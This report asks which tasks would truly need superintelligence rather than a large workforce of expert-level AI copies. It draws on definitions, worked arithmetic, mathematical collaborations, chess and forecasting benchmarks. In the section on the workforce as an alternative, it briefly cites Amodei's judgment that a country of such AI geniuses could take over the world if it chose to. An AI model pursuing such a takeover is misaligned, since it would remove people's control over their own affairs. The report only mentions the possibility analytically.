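# Which Practical Tasks Would Require Superintelligence?

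## What is superintelligence, and when does a task require it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Its supporters hope it would cure all diseases and reverse ageing, and bolder proposals include taking planets apart for building material or stopping a rival superintelligence. Some of these tasks may not require superintelligence, because a very large number of AI systems, each about as good as a human expert, might manage them with more time and money. Others may be impossible for any intelligence. To tell these cases apart, one must define the levels of AI ability and the word "requires".

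### Human level and expert level

Human-level AI is about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. The term is convenient but somewhat misleading. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people in every area, argued that people differ too much at any one kind of mental work for there to be a single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine that matches people on some will be far ahead or behind on others.

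One response is to name a reference person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI of roughly human breadth, and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent against it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a more detailed procedure. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's profile would show what share of the people it beats in each faculty. A system that beat at least half the sample in all ten would be close to "human-level" in the sense used here. This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical.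 Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking).

In this report, expert-level AI means AI that performs at or slightly above the level of the best human specialists in most fields. The word "expert" sometimes refers to a lower standard. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, a "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system exceeds everybody. Expert-level AI as defined here belongs near the top of that scale. It is also expert in more fields than any person, since nobody is at once a leading chemist, lawyer and programmer.

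The leading systems of December 2026 are not superintelligent, and they fit none of these levels neatly. They have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites both results and notes that current models remain weak at continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning.

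### Where superintelligence begins

In this report, superintelligence means AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Superhuman skill in a single field does not count, so AlphaGo is not superintelligent even though it plays the board game Go better than any human.

Some writers set the standard lower. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, uses "superintelligence" for AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it compares AI with individuals. This standard is too low for deciding which tasks require superintelligence, because people do hardly any of their largest projects alone. A research institute solves problems that none of its members could solve individually, and by this standard its ordinary work would seem to require superintelligence.

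Genewein and colleagues quantify the stronger standard. Under their definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of that time or less. Tens of thousands of people is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. Without this limit, they could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so they would match a superintelligence on every task.

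*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets out the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry, its overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do algebra that no group of dogs could do, however large or well organised.

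Bostrom added that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but perhaps not in what they can eventually do, since each could build the others. If a crowd of expert-level systems is allowed to build a quality superintelligence and hand it the task, then no task requires superintelligence and the question becomes trivial. The crowd must therefore do the task itself, as Genewein and colleagues require of their human experts.

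### Counting expert-years

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the best-known description of such a crowd in *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment and giving instructions to people, and it works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate jobs or together on one. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Below, "AI workforce" means a country of this kind whose members are at expert level.

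A workforce of a million copies running at ten times human speed would far exceed the DeepMind bar in expert-years of work. If "tens of thousands" of experts means 30,000, they would supply 300,000 expert-years over ten years. The copies would supply 10 million in a single year, about 33 times as much.

| Workforce | Expert-years per calendar year | Time to supply 300,000 expert-years |
|---|---|---|
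| 30,000 human experts | 30,000 | 10 years |
| 30,000 AI copies at 10 times human speed | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 1 million AI copies at 10 times human speed | 10 million | 11 days |
| 1 million AI copies at 100 times human speed | 100 million | 26 hours |

Even if no copy were much smarter than a person, the million copies could waste 97 percent of their effort on duplicated work and internal messages and still match the human group within a year. That is also the tenfold reduction in time that Genewein and colleagues require.

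Expert-years are a crude currency, though, because not all work divides. Suppose a project contains *P* expert-years of work that many minds can share and *S* years of thinking that has to happen in sequence, each step resting on the one before. With *N* copies at *s* times human speed and perfect coordination, the thinking takes

*T* = (*S* + *P*/*N*) / *s* years,

leaving aside experiments and construction, which have a pace of their own. For the million copies at tenfold speed, 300,000 shareable expert-years add only 11 days. Ten years of sequential thought add a full year, and a billion copies would not shorten it. *Superintelligence 5* has a homely case of the same thing: a person who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

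A better mind can reduce *S* and *P* themselves by finding a shorter route, which adding workers or speeding them up cannot do. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay on AI modestly above human ability, gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as it needs and who takes twice as long over each. The project then takes four times as long, and a large project has many more than two layers at which such losses multiply. Below some level of ability, the worker never finishes. The case that some tasks require superintelligence rests mostly on problems where the best route open to an expert is hopelessly long or where experts see no route.

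It is also uncertain how much extra minds add, even to work that can be divided. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. Taken at face value, this would mean that the additional scientists achieved nothing. The evidence is thin, because the count rests on four lists of significant advances, and such lists tend to have room for only so many entries in any period. A commenter who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy experiments there had been done first and each later one was much harder, and doubted that science cut back to its size in the 1700s would keep its present pace. Second Thoughts also expects diminishing returns, because a million Einsteins on one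 project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. Genewein and colleagues point out that human groups gain from the variety of their members as well as from sharing the load, and that how far a crowd of near-identical copies can gain the benefits of variety is an open research question.

These doubts reduce the workforce's lead but don't obviously eliminate it. The human experts face diminishing returns too. If results grew only with the square root of effort, the advantage of 10 million expert-years over 300,000 would fall from about 33-fold to a little under sixfold.

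### The workforce as the alternative

By this arithmetic, an AI workforce may pass the bar for superintelligence on a great many tasks, and some writers call such a workforce a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that going from AGI to millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would be the step to superintelligence. They also say that a single system with expert-level ability across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two main categories.

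This report instead treats an AI workforce as the alternative to superintelligence, even if the workforce's total output exceeds that of any human organisation. "Superintelligence" here means AI that outperforms groups of experts because it thinks much better than experts do, not merely because it has more or faster copies. This distinction is useful in practice because developers could build expert-level AI, copy it and go no further, which makes it reasonable to ask what superintelligence would add.

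Under the other convention, which counts a workforce of a million fast copies as superintelligence, any task too large for human organisations but within reach of that workforce would require superintelligence, and the list of such tasks would be long. Stopping short of superintelligence would then mean giving up the workforce as well, which would be a far greater sacrifice. The workforce could be dangerous under either convention. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined a country of 50 million such geniuses and judged that it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to.

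### "Requires" and "benefits"

A task *requires* superintelligence if a superintelligence could do it by a given deadline, with given resources and against given opposition, but no affordable AI workforce could do it under the same conditions. A task *benefits* from superintelligence if an AI workforce could also do it, but more slowly, at greater cost or less well. Tasks that even a superintelligence could not do, such as those that would violate physical law, belong to neither group.

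Catching a train shows why the definition has to include the conditions. Suppose the station is five kilometres away, an hour on foot or twenty minutes by bicycle. If the train leaves in two hours, a bicycle is helpful but not required. If it leaves in half an hour, the traveller needs one, and if it leaves in ten minutes, even a bicycle is too slow. Resources can remove the requirement, since a traveller who can afford a taxi doesn't need a bicycle. Opposition can create it, since a walker will lose the last seat to someone already cycling towards it, however late the train leaves.

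The same shift happens with research. A project that requires twenty years of sequential thinking would take about two years for a workforce that thinks ten times as fast. If the deadline is five years away, the project at most benefits from superintelligence. If the deadline is one year away, the project requires superintelligence, provided that a better mind working at the same speed could find a route at most half as long. A claim that a task "needs superintelligence" is therefore incomplete without a deadline.

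Whether a task requires superintelligence also depends on the budget, and what a given budget can buy changes quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. The trend may not last, and more capable systems may need much more computing power. But while it holds, some tasks that now require superintelligence will come to only benefit from it, even though the tasks themselves stay the same.

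Tasks with an opponent are different, because cheaper computing helps both sides. Genewein and colleagues expect today's AI abilities to become a cheap commodity, except in adversarial situations such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both have reason to increase their use sharply and only the most capable systems may be good enough. A workforce tackling a problem in nature can fall behind schedule and still finish, but extra time may not help at all against a rival that thinks better, since the rival gets the same extra time.

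## How can one tell a requirement from a mere benefit?

Nobody can directly test whether a task requires superintelligence, because neither a superintelligence nor a full AI workforce exists to attempt it. The evidence has to come from the task's structure and from how people have done on similar tasks. Six questions help sort the candidate tasks, though each can mislead when used alone.

### Can many workers share the work?

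If separate workers can each finish a piece of a task without understanding the rest, an AI workforce can do the task by adding copies, and superintelligence is at most a benefit. One online mathematics collaboration fits this description well. Its participants worked out which of many simple algebraic laws imply which others. Their paper, *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), reports that anyone could take a small set of implications and a single proof technique and ignore everything else. People without graduate training in mathematics contributed. Several methods each handled a large part of the collection, though none could handle all of it.

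Most mathematical research is harder to divide. According to the same paper, traditional projects involve a few extremely hard problems, and partial progress on them is difficult to use. Even when a project can be divided, someone may first have to work out how. Mathematicians translating a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture into Lean spent much of their effort in the first few days choosing a suitable framework.

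The Polymath projects brought large groups together to work on harder problems. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers began inviting anyone interested to collaborate on research problems in the comments of a blog. According to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), the guidelines encouraged a rapid exchange of informal ideas rather than parallel sub-tasks. The paper also describes a smaller trial in which 27 people solved an olympiad problem in 74 minutes. Results on research problems have been mixed, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants. The first project found a new proof of an important theorem in about six weeks. Another sought a faster way to locate prime numbers and ended with a modest partial result. Several stalled when their early ideas met obstacles that nobody could overcome.

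The retrospective concerns gaps between primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 70,000,000 apart. This was the first finite limit proved without relying on an unproved conjecture. A group with a dozen or two active members then lowered the limit to 4,680 in about three months. They split into five teams, and when one team improved an estimate, the next used it to get a better limit. No member had to absorb the whole 163-page argument. Lowering the limit below 4,680 looked very hard. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a simpler argument that lowered it to 600 without using the most difficult part of Zhang's work. With Maynard's help, the group lowered it to 246.

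The group cut the limit the most, about 15,000-fold compared with less than eightfold for Maynard. But the group was improving a method that Zhang had introduced, and the better method came from outside the group's joint work. Something similar happened with the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of plus and minus ones. A Polymath group worked on it in 2010 and again briefly in 2012 without solving it. In 2015 one participant, Terence Tao, solved it by combining some of the group's arguments with a new result of his own. Large groups seem to be good at exploiting an idea but less reliable at finding the next one.

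The next idea may not need a superhuman mind. Maynard and Tao independently reached similar conclusions about prime gaps at about the same time, so a workforce of thousands of equally able minds would probably have found the same shortcut.

There is also some evidence that a crowd makes its best members more productive. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) analysed the posts from five Polymath projects that led to publications. In four of them, the most active tenth of participants wrote about 80 percent of the posts. Yet when twice as many people were active on a given day, the number of posts rose about 2.75-fold, and the core members wrote more when more occasional contributors were around. In one project, the occasional contributors also produced the largest share of innovative posts (those unlike what came before and similar to what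 came after). These figures somewhat overstate the crowd's effect, because they count posts rather than progress, they leave out projects that stalled without a publication, and people may be more active on days when the discussion is already going well.

Other experiments gave each person only a fragment of the problem. *solving math problems by relay* discusses one in which players took short turns and passed their work to the next person. One problem needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and the relay worked there because a player could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. A large task may contain thousands of such steps and one that requires understanding the whole task. Whether adding workers is enough then depends on that one step.

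### Can more time replace better thinking?

A workforce that thinks fast can make up for slow progress if the deadline leaves enough time. For some tasks, however, a worker's results level off before reaching the goal, and running the worker faster only makes the results level off sooner.

*AI R D Evaluation Report*, from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, compared human experts with early AI agents on the same machine-learning research tasks. The agents could generate and test solutions more than ten times faster than the people, and they were ahead when both had two hours. With eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the people scored twice as high as the best agent. Newer models have long since overtaken those agents, so the scores are out of date. But the comparison shows that a fast worker can gain less from extra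 time than a slow one, so a short test can give the wrong idea of who would do better with more time.

Levelling off can also be temporary. In the second phase of the prime-gap project, one approach required a certain measure of efficiency to exceed 2. Over a long, frustrating period, the group raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951 through smaller refinements. After several weeks of effort, they stumbled on a new trick that raised it to 2.018. The extra weeks helped because they gave the same people a chance to find a different method, although anyone watching the earlier figures might reasonably have concluded that more time would not help.

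### Can others check an answer they could not have found?

When an answer is far easier to check than to find, as many are, a workforce can make an enormous number of fallible attempts and keep only those that pass. The participants in the equational project relied on this by having Lean check their proofs. Many of their informal proofs contained errors, but they could still combine partial and fallible contributions into a complete result. AI systems used Lean in the same way for many of their proofs in 2026.

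An answer can be easy to check but hard to find. Anyone can try a combination on a lock in a second, but if the combination has twenty digits, a million workers each trying one per second would need about three million years to try them all. Someone who understood the mechanism might open the lock in an afternoon. A task whose answers are easy to check can therefore still require superintelligence if there are too many possibilities to search and only a better mind would see how to narrow them.

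Outside mathematics and software, few fields have anything like Lean. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could check an argument when each of them saw only one step. The arguments supported claims about film reviews, and the participants saw neither the review nor the other steps. When they judged only the main claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. When they also judged the supporting steps, their combined verdicts beat chance and exposed some of the invalid arguments. This is a modest success with short arguments about films, and a workforce judging a design for a new medicine this way would need to be right much more often.

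If only a superintelligence can check the answer to a task, people would have to accept that answer on trust. The task would remain undone if nobody dared to use the answer, so it is a less clear example of a requirement than it may seem.

### Is thinking the bottleneck?

Amodei approaches this question with an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, one can ask how much better or sooner a task would get done with more intelligence and everything else unchanged. He calls this improvement the *returns to intelligence*.

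Amodei lists five factors other than intelligence that can limit a task. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. The second is data. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead. The fourth is constraints from people, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and habit. Nuclear power and supersonic flight worked technically, but he thinks regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced their impact. The fifth is physical law, such as the limit on the speed of travel.

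Physical law makes some tasks impossible at any level of intelligence. The other factors usually slow both a superintelligence and a workforce. A task that depends mainly on those factors is therefore unlikely to require superintelligence, unless a better mind could find a way around them that experts would miss.

Amodei accepts that many of these limits loosen over time. Researchers might use cell cultures instead of live animals, build instruments that collect the missing data, or reform the clinical trial system. Some readers of his essay thought he still gave the limits too much weight. One replied that AI would put many times more intellectual labour into a problem than civilisation has ever put into any topic, and asked how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks were unavoidable. Another expected that even human-like robots would speed up experiments at least tenfold.

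This reply is a good answer to anyone who treats today's delays as permanent, but it is weaker as an argument for superintelligence. Nobody has ruled out a shortcut, but that does not show that one exists, let alone that someone would find it before a deadline. An AI workforce, too, could supply a vast amount of intellectual labour.

A simple formula separates faster thinking from better judgement. Suppose a project needs *n* serial experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last and takes *e* years. It also needs *w* years of thinking at human speed, and the AI thinks *s* times faster than people. The project then takes

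*T* = *n* × *e* + *w* / *s* years.

Take a project with one-year experiments and eight years of thinking.

| Serial experiments | Human speed | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 years | 12.8 years | 12.08 years | 12 years |
| 4 | 12 years | 4.8 years | 4.08 years | 4 years |

The first hundredfold speed-up saves almost eight years, and all further speed-ups together save about a month. Judgement that reduces twelve experiments to four saves another eight years. Amodei mentions that an AI might design the first round of experiments so well that the second could go straight to the key questions. He also thinks some rounds can't be skipped, because researchers learn things from them that nobody could deduce.

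A rich workforce can also reduce the number of rounds by starting the follow-ups to every possible result of an experiment, without waiting to see which one it needs. If every experiment has three possible results, three steps then take one year and 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 experiments, and the twelve-step project takes four years and 52 experiments. Fitting all twelve steps into one year would take 265,720 experiments. So money can replace a good deal of judgement, but the number of experiments soon becomes impractical. The method also fails if researchers can't list the possible results in advance, or if each step has to happen in the same patient or machine as the last.

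Whether the project requires superintelligence then depends on its deadline. If it has to finish within ten years at a hundredfold speed-up, there is time for nine rounds. It requires superintelligence only if a superintelligence could finish in nine rounds and no affordable workforce could, whether by judgement or by running experiments in parallel.

### Signs of high returns to intelligence

Amodei judges whether better thinking would help a field by looking at how its past discoveries came about. He estimates that in biology, about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress, and most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things. He finds three signs that intelligence was the limiting factor.

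One sign is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that the discoveries often come years after they were possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A third sign is that successful projects are often small and improvised, so a lack of money had not been the obstacle.

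All three signs have other possible explanations. Early success brings a scientist funding, good students and attention, which make a second success more likely even without greater talent. A late discovery may mean that hardly anyone was looking, in which case more searchers of ordinary ability would have found it sooner. And people remember the small projects that succeed but rarely hear about the many that fail.

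Even if Amodei reads the signs correctly, they show a shortage of human talent rather than a need for superhuman talent. He concludes that the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented, creative researchers. An AI workforce would supply those researchers. He also thinks that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, though he is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one. High returns to intelligence show that a field would benefit from more capable AI. To show that a task requires superintelligence, one would need evidence that the returns stay high even after AI surpasses the best experts.

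### Do the returns level off?

A neuroscientist and an economist have put the case that they do into a mathematical model. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into two sectors. The physical sector produces *P*, everything that takes bodies, machines or presence, and the intelligence sector produces *I*, everything that people or AI can do virtually. Total output *Y* is

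*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here τ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the physical sector, and ρ, which is always below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without enough of the other. If *P* then stays fixed while *I* grows without limit, *I*^ρ approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × *P*. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the inputs are substitutes, and output has no ceiling.

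The difference is easy to see with made-up values. Let *P* equal 1 and τ equal 0.5.

| Intelligence *I* | Output if complements (ρ = −1) | Output if substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

Kording and Marinescu assume complements in their main scenario and take the strength of the effect from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing. Kording's *Intelligence saturation*, a shorter piece for general readers, gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely better brain, who would still miss some balls because muscles contract only so fast.

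If the assumption holds, it weakens the case for superintelligence more than the case for an AI workforce. In the middle column, a workforce that raised *I* to 100 would already reach 99 percent of the ceiling, so a better mind could add almost nothing.

The evidence for the assumption is suggestive at best. Kording and Marinescu note that measured cognitive ability declines slightly among the very highest earners. They also cite a long-running study of children with IQs above 140 that excluded two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. Both examples involve small differences between people, and the second may reflect the limits of IQ tests more than those of intelligence. Research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year as the number of researchers has grown, which shows declining returns to adding researchers but not what better minds would achieve. Chatbots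 saved Danish workers only about 3 percent of their time, but those chatbots were much weaker than the systems of late 2026.

The ceiling also depends on *P* staying fixed. A reader of Kording's piece objected that robots may be limited mainly by their intelligence rather than their hardware. If so, better AI would also expand the physical sector and raise the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu say that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. Even if *P* is fixed, the model is a poor guide to a single task with a threshold, such as a cure that either works or doesn't, because it describes the output of a whole economy, which grows smoothly.

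### Must the doer outthink an opponent?

A solution to a problem in nature only has to work well enough, while one used against an opponent must also withstand the opponent's best reply. The presence of an opponent is therefore the most direct sign that a task may require superintelligence, at least if the opponent is itself superintelligent.

A 1999 chess game shows how well a large group can do against a stronger player. The world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. Three years earlier another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of voters. The 1999 team was much better organised, with four young official analysts, a discussion forum, and help from grandmasters and chess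 software. One of the analysts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected everyone's suggestions and refutations in a single tree of analysis, and the team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

Later computer analysis proved that the position after the team's 50th move was a draw with best play. The team made the losing move on its 54th turn, when the voters followed a mistaken recommendation from Krush. Another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have held the draw. The team lost partly because it failed to recognise the right answer after one of its analysts had found it.

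One game is limited evidence. The team included some very strong players, and Kasparov admitted afterwards that he had read its public discussion. The gap between a champion and a well-organised crowd may also be tiny compared with the gap between an expert and a superintelligence. Still, the game is a reason not to assume that the better thinker always wins easily. A side that needs only a draw, or that starts with more resources, may hold out against a cleverer opponent.

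### Does nature already show that the result is possible?

If a living thing already does what a task calls for, the task does not violate any physical law. Amodei applies this test to ageing. Some turtles live for 200 years, so he sees no reason to think that human lifespans are at a theoretical upper limit. Sometimes the tool itself also exists in nature, as CRISPR did. Evolution produced both the turtle and CRISPR without intelligence, by trial and error on an enormous scale. In principle, then, enough time and enough trials can completely replace intelligence, but they would take too long for almost any human deadline.

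We can infer little about a task's difficulty from finding an example in nature. A turtle develops from the start as a long-lived animal, whereas a treatment for ageing would have to alter a person who is already old. We can infer even less from the absence of a natural example. No animal evolved a way to reach orbit, but people managed it with ordinary human intelligence.

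## Which tasks are beyond any intelligence?

Some tasks would be impossible even for a superintelligence. People often list them among the tasks that need superintelligence, because it is easy to assume that a better mind could do anything humans can't. Genewein and colleagues name six kinds of limit that would bind any superintelligence: fundamental physics, the pace of the real world, the difficulty of rearranging matter, ignorance, the resources that computation requires, and logic. They also warn that these limits rarely show whether a specific task is possible. Nobody can deduce from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

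### Limits from physics

No signal travels faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so anyone who sends a question there must wait at least 8.4 years for a reply. Construction takes time and energy, and an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately can go no faster than the process it studies, as in long medical trials.

Computing also takes a minimum amount of energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use far more, but even the minimum rules out some brute-force methods. If a computer tried all 10⁷⁷ or so possible values of a 256-bit encryption key and erased one bit per key, it would use about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun would need about two trillion times the present age of the universe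 to give off that much energy.

This calculation rules out only one method of breaking the encryption. A computer that erased no bits could in principle avoid the energy requirement. A quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of steps. The attacker might also find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

### Limits from logic and computation

The best-known limit from logic is the halting problem: no program can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program *H* always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D* itself, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either way *H* is wrong about *D*, so *H* cannot exist. The argument applies to any mind that a computer could simulate, however intelligent.

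But this limit applies only to a method that works for every program. Programmers can often prove that a particular program stops, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

Other problems are solvable in principle but would take too much computation. If every extra component doubles the number of combinations to check, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more components, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Three hundred yes-or-no choices already have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues on these grounds that no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome of a realistic decision. That seems right, but people run hospitals and airlines without doing so, and an AI would not have to either. Genewein and colleagues point out that many of these limits describe the worst case, and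 that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation. For example, a delivery company can use a short route without proving that it is the shortest.

Limits on computing time are also less certain than limits from logic. The halting problem is provably unsolvable, but the claim that many important problems take exponential time is only a conjecture. One such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations that AI systems produced. If one of them is correct, the time needed to solve some problems grows more slowly with problem size than most researchers had assumed.

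### Missing data and chaos

Better thinking can't replace information that nobody has. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a theoretical ideal learner that considers every explanation a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No other learner makes fewer prediction mistakes on average across the possible worlds these explanations describe. AIXI still makes some mistakes because it has to learn from observation which world it is in. It also needs unlimited computation, so any real superintelligence would do worse.

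People can be too quick to decide that information is lost. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls to charcoal, and attempts to unroll them destroyed many. Researchers have since used X-ray scans to read passages from scrolls that are still rolled up.

In a chaotic system, a lack of precise data becomes a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast grow tenfold every five days, and that the forecast is useless once the temperature is off by one degree. If the initial measurement is off by *e* degrees, the forecast lasts

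*T* = 5 × log₁₀(1/*e*) days.

| Initial error (degrees) | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 days |
| 0.00001 | 25 days |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 55 days |
| 10⁻⁷³ | 1 year |

Making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only 15 days. The random motion of molecules makes the temperature of a cubic metre of air fluctuate by roughly 10⁻¹¹ degrees, and in this example even measurements that precise would allow a forecast of less than two months. The real limit is shorter, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. The calculation already assumes a perfect weather model, so a superintelligence could not extend the limit by building a better one.

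### Why control can succeed where prediction fails

Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will be leaning a minute from now, but many children can keep one upright on a palm for that long by watching it and correcting each small tilt before it grows.

If errors grow tenfold in five days, they grow by only about 26 percent in half a day. A controller that acts every half day and removes slightly more than a fifth of the error each time can therefore keep the system near its target indefinitely, using forecasts no longer than half a day.

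Controlling a system also requires acting quickly enough and with enough force. A broom is light enough to balance by hand, but a hurricane releases heat much faster than all the world's power stations generate electricity. Chaos might help, because a small push can grow into a large effect, but someone would have to predict that effect well enough to know where to push. Whether anyone could steer a hurricane is therefore an open question.

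### Are human forecasters already near the ceiling?

Predicting social events may have a similar limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error" because of randomness in the events, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

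The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with an 80 percent chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.16, and one who says 70 percent expects 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that the second term is already small for the best human forecasters. But *p* depends on the available information, so a forecaster who knows more may face a smaller irreducible error. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, and adds that nobody yet knows what that limit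 is.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run the most direct test. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament of early 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots based on their results on other questions. The professionals had three days to discuss and forecast each question, while the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the next season.

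| Season | Bots' average score | Extra probability the professionals typically gave the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons was too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters made the team worse.

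A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026. By July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

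This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024 and the institute has to adjust for the different questions. Good Judgment made this its main objection in *Not So Fast*, though as the superforecasters' own company it has an interest in the result. Forecasters could also copy the market price, which they see on the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters and found none that demonstrably beat that price.

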